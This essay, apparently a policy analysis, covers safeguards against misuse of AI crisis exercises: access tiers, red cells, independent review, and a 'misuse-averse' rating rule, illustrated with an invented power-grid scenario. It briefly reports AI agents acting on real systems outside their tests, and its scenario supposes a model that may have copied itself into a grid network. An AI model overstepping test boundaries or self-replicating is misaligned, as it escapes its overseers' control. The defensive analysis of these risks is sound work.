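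Testing a bill this way lets Congress change the text when the agent finds a way around it, and gives defenders time to act on the results before the law takes effect. But the test records would rank the bill's weaknesses by their usefulness to an attacker, and Congress might pass the bill without fixing all of them. The trained agent would also be dual-use, since an agency could use it to plan attacks on someone else's defences instead of testing American ones. CSIS's article doesn't discuss who should hold the agent or its records.

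CSIS also claims that the exercise showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but one session can't show that because nobody knows what Beijing would have done in the same position. Benjamin Jensen, who wrote the account of Red Kraken with Emily Harding, also led the nuclear benchmark, which recommends repeated runs because one run cannot characterise a model. By that standard, Red Kraken is a promising demonstration but needs many more runs, preferably with human experts playing China in some and a simple sorting program in others, for comparison.

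In 2026, AI agents acted on real systems outside the tests they were undergoing. CSIS notes one such case, involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face. Exercises that give live agents working tools therefore need to isolate the agents from outside networks.

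## Rules for designing, sharing and using an exercise

Official guidance already covers most stages of an exercise, but many of its rules aim to make the exercise run smoothly and teach something, not to prevent misuse. American organisers of emergency exercises can follow the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), a common method for planning, running and evaluating them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lists the February 2020 revision as the latest. The programme still appears to be in use, since a Federal Register notice of June 2026, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), invited comments on its documents. British defence staff can use the Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017).

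An invented exercise helps show how far such rules deal with dual use and what organisers would have to add. Suppose an energy ministry plans an exercise in which engineers find a foreign AI model running in the control network of a regional power grid. Nobody knows whether a government planted the model, a contractor installed it by mistake or it copied itself there. The ministry wants to prepare to keep the power on, but the exercise could also produce a list of the grid's weakest points and an argument for attacking data centres abroad.

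### Before the players arrive

In the Ministry of Defence's design steps, organisers first set the aim and then identify how they will use the results, well before anyone writes a scenario. HSEEP calls for measurable objectives. In its example, a city's staff must issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification. The energy ministry could similarly ask players to establish who may disconnect an affected substation, and how quickly. An aim such as "explore responses to foreign AI" would allow almost any later use.

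The organisers could also list the uses they rule out, such as choosing targets abroad. This suggestion is an inference from the dual-use problem, since the Ministry of Defence's eleven steps for designing an analytical wargame include no check for misuse. Writing the list takes little time, but it limits how far the organisers can follow up an unexpected result. The list mainly restrains a sponsor whose aims change, because participants can object that a request for targets breaks the agreement they played under.

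A written purpose cannot restrain a sponsor who has an aggressive aim from the start. Between the world wars, the German army developed Blitzkrieg by using map-based wargames to work out a doctrine for forces it did not have, then testing the most promising ideas in the field with substitutes for forbidden equipment. The Ministry of Defence cites this as evidence that wargames are useful.

Organisers often invent the countries involved, which makes the exercise documents less useful to an outsider and less alarming to a rival who obtains them. But a sponsor can quickly replace invented details with real ones. At 10 a.m. on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Joint Staff asked Mark Herman, who designed the commercial board game Gulf Strike, for a wargame of the crisis. He had adapted his game by 3 p.m., and military planners then used it with real information about forces.

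Inventing everything would also defeat the exercise's protective purpose, because players can't find gaps in real laws by working with fictional ones. The energy ministry could use its real laws and agencies but invent the foreign country and the layout of the grid.

The plot can be one-sided even if the names are fictional. If the second turn always reveals that a hostile government planted the model, players learn that suspicion is rewarded. The organisers could write a second ending, in which a contractor made a mistake, and randomly choose one of the two for each group. This safeguard is also inferred. It would make the results harder to compare, since with six groups, only about three would play each ending.

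The list of options should also be balanced. CSIS's games on AI and escalation already used a balanced menu, although the idea that one would help prevent misuse is an inference. Equal numbers of each kind of response are not enough if "ask the foreign government for help" appears beside a cyber operation with a name, a unit and a timetable. The cooperative option should specify whom to call, what evidence to hand over, what to ask for and what to do if the other side refuses. This detail takes staff time to write and gives players more to read in a short session.

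Someone should also argue the rival's case. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes a red cell, which plays the opposing force, from a red team, which challenges an organisation's own plans and assumptions. In the grid exercise, the red cell would decide how the foreign government reacts to an attack on its data centre. The red team would ask why everyone assumes a model built abroad is under foreign control.

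Red cells and red-team reviews are both established practice. The *Red Teaming Handbook* (2024), a British defence guide, includes separate guidance for red cells. Mengesha and colleagues report that the UK's National Capabilities Assessment, which covers 23 government capabilities for responding to crises, had its first red-team review in 2026.

A good red cell makes it harder for a sponsor to believe that a strike would go unanswered, but it needs people who know the rival well. It also creates a risk, because members who play the attacker as well as the rival may work out a way into the grid that the organisers had not considered.

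### Who sees what

HSEEP controls access partly through the planners, whom it calls "trusted agents". They don't usually play, and they decide early whether anyone needs a security clearance. They also mark sensitive documents and decide who receives them. In exercises where people carry out a response instead of discussing it, only the staff who run and evaluate the session get the full list of scripted events.

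Some of this secrecy does more to keep players surprised than to protect the public. Under HSEEP, a press release issued before an exercise omits the type of threat and anything else that could spoil the exercise for participants. Surprise no longer matters once the session is over, so organisers need to decide separately what to publish afterwards.

Vetting makes it harder for an outsider to get the material through a careless or disloyal participant, but it doesn't affect what the sponsor does with it. Vetting also narrows the group, and may exclude the engineer who best understands the grid's control software because they have no clearance. The Ministry of Defence warns that a game may suffer if all the players are military officers or have similar experience.

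After the session, organisers can publish different versions for different readers. HSEEP's report template, the *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), has a field for a protective marking. The *Cyber Storm 2020 After-Action Report* (2020), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is marked TLP:WHITE, the Traffic Light Protocol's label for documents that anyone may share. In Britain, the *Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub* has the job of running wargames at all levels of classification, across government and with allies.

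The energy ministry could divide its material in this way:

| Version | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | A few ministry staff and the reviewers | Options, weaknesses and the reasons for decisions |
| Repair notice | The operator of each affected site | That site's weaknesses and a deadline for fixing them |
| Allied version | Governments with similar grids | The scenario and the capabilities players needed |
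| Public report | Anyone | Missing powers, general lessons and progress on repairs |

The public version can describe functions instead of methods of attack, as Mengesha and colleagues already do. For example, it can include the requirement that the operator be able to disconnect an AI model within an hour, so that citizens know what to expect, but omit the name of the maintenance account through which the model got in, which would show an attacker where to start. The operator still needs such details privately, because an engineer can't repair a weakness described only as a missing function. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that allies can easily exchange a library of scenarios if it contains threat models and no intelligence.

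Four versions take longer to write than one, and an attacker who obtained two could compare them to see what the ministry had removed. Writing the public report from scratch, instead of blacking out parts of the full one, would reduce this risk. Officials may also keep too much secret. The Ministry of Defence notes that findings from Cold War wargames seldom became public, for political or classification reasons, and that the games became formulaic and focused on narrow scenarios.

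An expiry date on each restriction would help, preferably one tied to the repair of the underlying weakness. HSEEP already calls for organisations to give every corrective action an owner and a deadline and to track it until it is complete. This is probably the most useful existing rule against exploitation because it gets weaknesses repaired.

A Russian naval wargame of 1902–03 shows why secrecy is a poor substitute for acting on an exercise's findings. Its report concluded that the best way to defeat Russia's squadrons in the Far East was a surprise attack without a declaration of war. The admiral who umpired the game seems to have ignored the report, and in February 1904 Japan attacked Port Arthur in this way. The Ministry of Defence doesn't suggest that Japan had seen the report. If Japan hadn't, restricting who could read it would not have helped Russia.

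Outside review for information hazards is better established in biology than in AI crisis exercises. In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that two journals leave out details from papers on experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. In March 2012 the board supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year. Reviewers can therefore intervene before publication, but the same experts may judge very similar material differently within months.

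For exercises, such a review is an inferred safeguard. It would delay publication, and more people would know the weaknesses. The energy ministry would need at least one reviewer who understands attacks on power grids and one who knows how long repairs take. Professional codes offer these reviewers little guidance. For example, the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics requires computing professionals to avoid harm. This applies to someone who builds an automated exercise, but it isn't enough to decide whether to publish a particular paragraph.

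### Limits on the sponsor

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using simulations to inform policy. These preconditions could also restrain the sponsor of an exercise, but they were written for simulated populations, so applying them to crisis exercises takes some judgement.

The first precondition is not to treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Luo and colleagues argue that better data can't solve the problem, because past discrimination shaped the records modellers would check the simulation against. Once a doubtful result enters the policy record, later modellers may treat it as an established baseline. Luo and colleagues therefore want developers to check such simulations against what communities report about themselves and to disclose what the model can't capture. If this is impossible, developers should leave the group out of the simulation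 and state the omission prominently.

This applies to any exercise in which organisers script the public's behaviour. Suppose the grid scenario includes riots in an immigrant district during the blackout. If "unrest in immigrant areas" then appears in the after-action report, the police could use it to justify heavier patrols there, even though the unrest was a scriptwriter's guess. The energy ministry could leave the riots out and lose almost nothing, unless it wants to rehearse maintaining public order.

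The second precondition is that the people represented in the simulation take part. Luo and colleagues want communities to help choose the scenarios, the assumptions and the outcomes to measure, rather than only comment on finished results. Communities should later get the results in plain language and a formal chance to dispute how officials interpret them. HSEEP already goes some way towards this by telling planners to invite community representatives and people with disabilities throughout the planning. For example, somebody who depends on a ventilator at home might notice that a ministry's blackout plan relies on charged telephones.

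Participation is much harder to apply to an adversary. The energy ministry can't let a possible attacker help design the exercise, though the two could hold a separate exercise on how to exchange warnings. An expert in the red cell can represent the foreign government's interests but has no right to consent on its behalf.

Accountability, the third precondition, transfers best to exercises. Luo and colleagues divide it into a record of who made each important choice, validation that the commissioning body doesn't control, and a way for affected people to challenge the results. The Ministry of Defence already asks designers to keep an audit trail of their decisions and reasons. The grid operator could use such a record to challenge a finding about its own site, but a foreign government would normally have no such opportunity.

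A business wargame shows why the sponsor should not control validation. At the end of the Cold War, the head of FMC Corporation, an American maker of armoured vehicles, wanted a merger with a division of General Dynamics. A different partner came out better in his company's wargame, so he had the team repeat it several times with new assumptions. He eventually accepted the result and asked why nobody had told him the merger was a bad idea. According to the Ministry of Defence, an employee replied that it was because the merger had been his idea.

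If one of the repeats had supported the merger, he could have stopped there and reported only that run. A ministry looking for support for a strike could do the same. Recording every run, including abandoned ones, would let a reviewer see this and would take very little work.

Luo and colleagues also propose "simulation development and deployment reports", based partly on the model cards that describe an AI model's performance. Each report would cover who built a simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it, and who should interpret the results. Developers would keep updating the report to record how people used the simulation, including failures.

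For crisis exercises, the more valuable part of a deployment report would be its record of later uses. An after-action report covers the session and the repairs that should follow. But if military planners asked for the energy ministry's option list six months later, the ministry would have to add their names and reasons to the deployment report. This wouldn't stop a determined government, but it would make it harder for officials to present the resulting plan as the players' recommendation. Luo and colleagues think even voluntary rules can work while only a small community builds and uses these simulations. They may also work for AI crisis exercises, since a few organisations run many of them.

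### The misuse-averse rule

Organisers can also judge the options themselves. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a "misuse-averse" rule, under which governments would build only capabilities whose use takes state money and effort but doesn't endanger third parties.

They don't give a formula under that name, but the "do-no-harm" rule in their pilot matches the description. It counts scenarios much as the no-regret rule does, again requiring at least a partial effect ($E \geq 2$), but it accepts only financial and operational costs ($X = 1$):

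$$\text{misuse-averse}(c) = \left|\{\, s : E_{c,s} \geq 2,\ X_{c,s} = 1 \,\}\right|$$

The middle level of harm ($X = 2$) fails here, although the no-regret rule accepts it. At the highest level ($X = 3$), the harm lasts for years after the measure ends or falls on people who faced little of the original danger.

The energy ministry could apply the rule to its players' options before anyone writes the report. All the ratings here are invented, and the last column is an addition to the method:

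| Option | Effect, $E$ | Harm if used as intended, $X$ | Passes the rule? | Harm if misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the grid by hand while engineers remove the model | 2 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Give the ministry permanent access to AI companies' customer records | 2 | 1 | Yes | 3 |
| Cut off power to every data centre in the region | 3 | 2 | No | 3 |
| Disable the foreign data centre that controls the model | 3 | 3 | No | 3 |

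Despite its name, the rule doesn't measure misuse, because raters assess a capability at the point when a well-meaning government would use it. Access to customer records therefore looks harmless, even though a government could use it to watch its opponents. Rating each option again, on the assumption that the government is acting in bad faith or has blamed the wrong country, would correct this, and only running the grid by hand would then pass.

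Raters also avoid counting a harm that they have already attributed to another capability. This sensibly prevents double counting, but it could make a list of foreign data centres look harmless because all the damage is attributed to a strike on them. Organisers should therefore rate options together if one is useful mainly as preparation for another.

The rule could also exclude too much. In the pilot, the only capabilities needed in existential scenarios but not in globally catastrophic ones were for containing computing power, AI models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Some of these measures would hurt people who rely on the systems, so a government that followed only this rule might be unprepared for the worst cases. The energy ministry would do better to use the rule to flag options rather than exclude them. Options that fail the rule could stay in the full record, with a note on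 the evidence and authority officials would need before using them.

### Conflicts in the grid exercise

The hardest conflict is between secrecy and independent review. A reviewer has to read the option list to check whether the energy ministry kept to its stated purpose, but the ministry has good reasons to limit who sees it. The ministry could give the full record to a reviewer who has a security clearance but answers to parliament or a national audit office. The reviewer would then say publicly whether the ministry had kept to its purpose, without describing the options. Citizens would have to trust the reviewer's judgment, and people with clearances may share the ministry's outlook.

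Accountability can also make players less frank. Under HSEEP, evaluators observe discussions in which nobody attributes remarks to individuals. Without that protection, an official might hesitate to call a minister's favourite option illegal. The ministry can keep most of the accountability and frankness by naming the sponsor and organisers as responsible for their choices and keeping the players anonymous.

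Community participation conflicts with vetting in only part of the exercise. Residents can help write about how a long blackout would affect them without learning how the AI model entered the control network.

The Ministry of Defence wants findings from exercises distributed and collected in a central repository so that later teams can use them. For AI exercises, such a repository would also reveal the country's weaknesses. The energy ministry could send the repository lessons about running exercises and leave details of weak sites with the operators who have to repair them.

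The energy ministry could reduce many of these conflicts by leaving strikes out of the exercise. It has no forces to carry one out, and its players have enough to do keeping hospitals supplied and removing the model. Omitting strikes would protect against misuse by the sponsor more reliably than a later promise to handle the option list carefully. But the armed forces might then discuss a strike on their own, without hearing from the people who would have to keep the grid running if the other side retaliated. If the government wants to examine a strike, a separate exercise with a strong red cell and someone from the grid operator would be safer than adding one late to this exercise.

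### Trials of the safeguards

Official use of a rule shows that organisers can follow it, but not that it prevents misuse. Luo and colleagues argue for their preconditions but report no trial of them. Mengesha and colleagues' pilot didn't test whether a government that used the misuse-averse rule would behave better.

Some safeguards would be fairly easy to test. To find out whether describing functions protects a grid, researchers could give one group of security specialists the full report on a fictional grid and another group the public version. Both groups would plan an attack, and engineers who didn't know which version each person had read would judge whether the plans were workable. With 20 people in each group, the shares producing a workable plan would have to differ by about 30 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Detecting a 10-point difference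 would take about 190 people in each group. The plans would be hazardous if the fictional grid resembled a real one, so the researchers would need to keep them private.

Organisers could run a similar experiment on the design of option lists by randomly giving some groups detailed cooperative options and others only brief ones, then comparing how often the groups choose force. CSIS's escalation games show that random assignment is possible even with senior players. It would be much harder to test whether a written purpose or a deployment report restrains a sponsor, because any misuse might happen years later and in secret.
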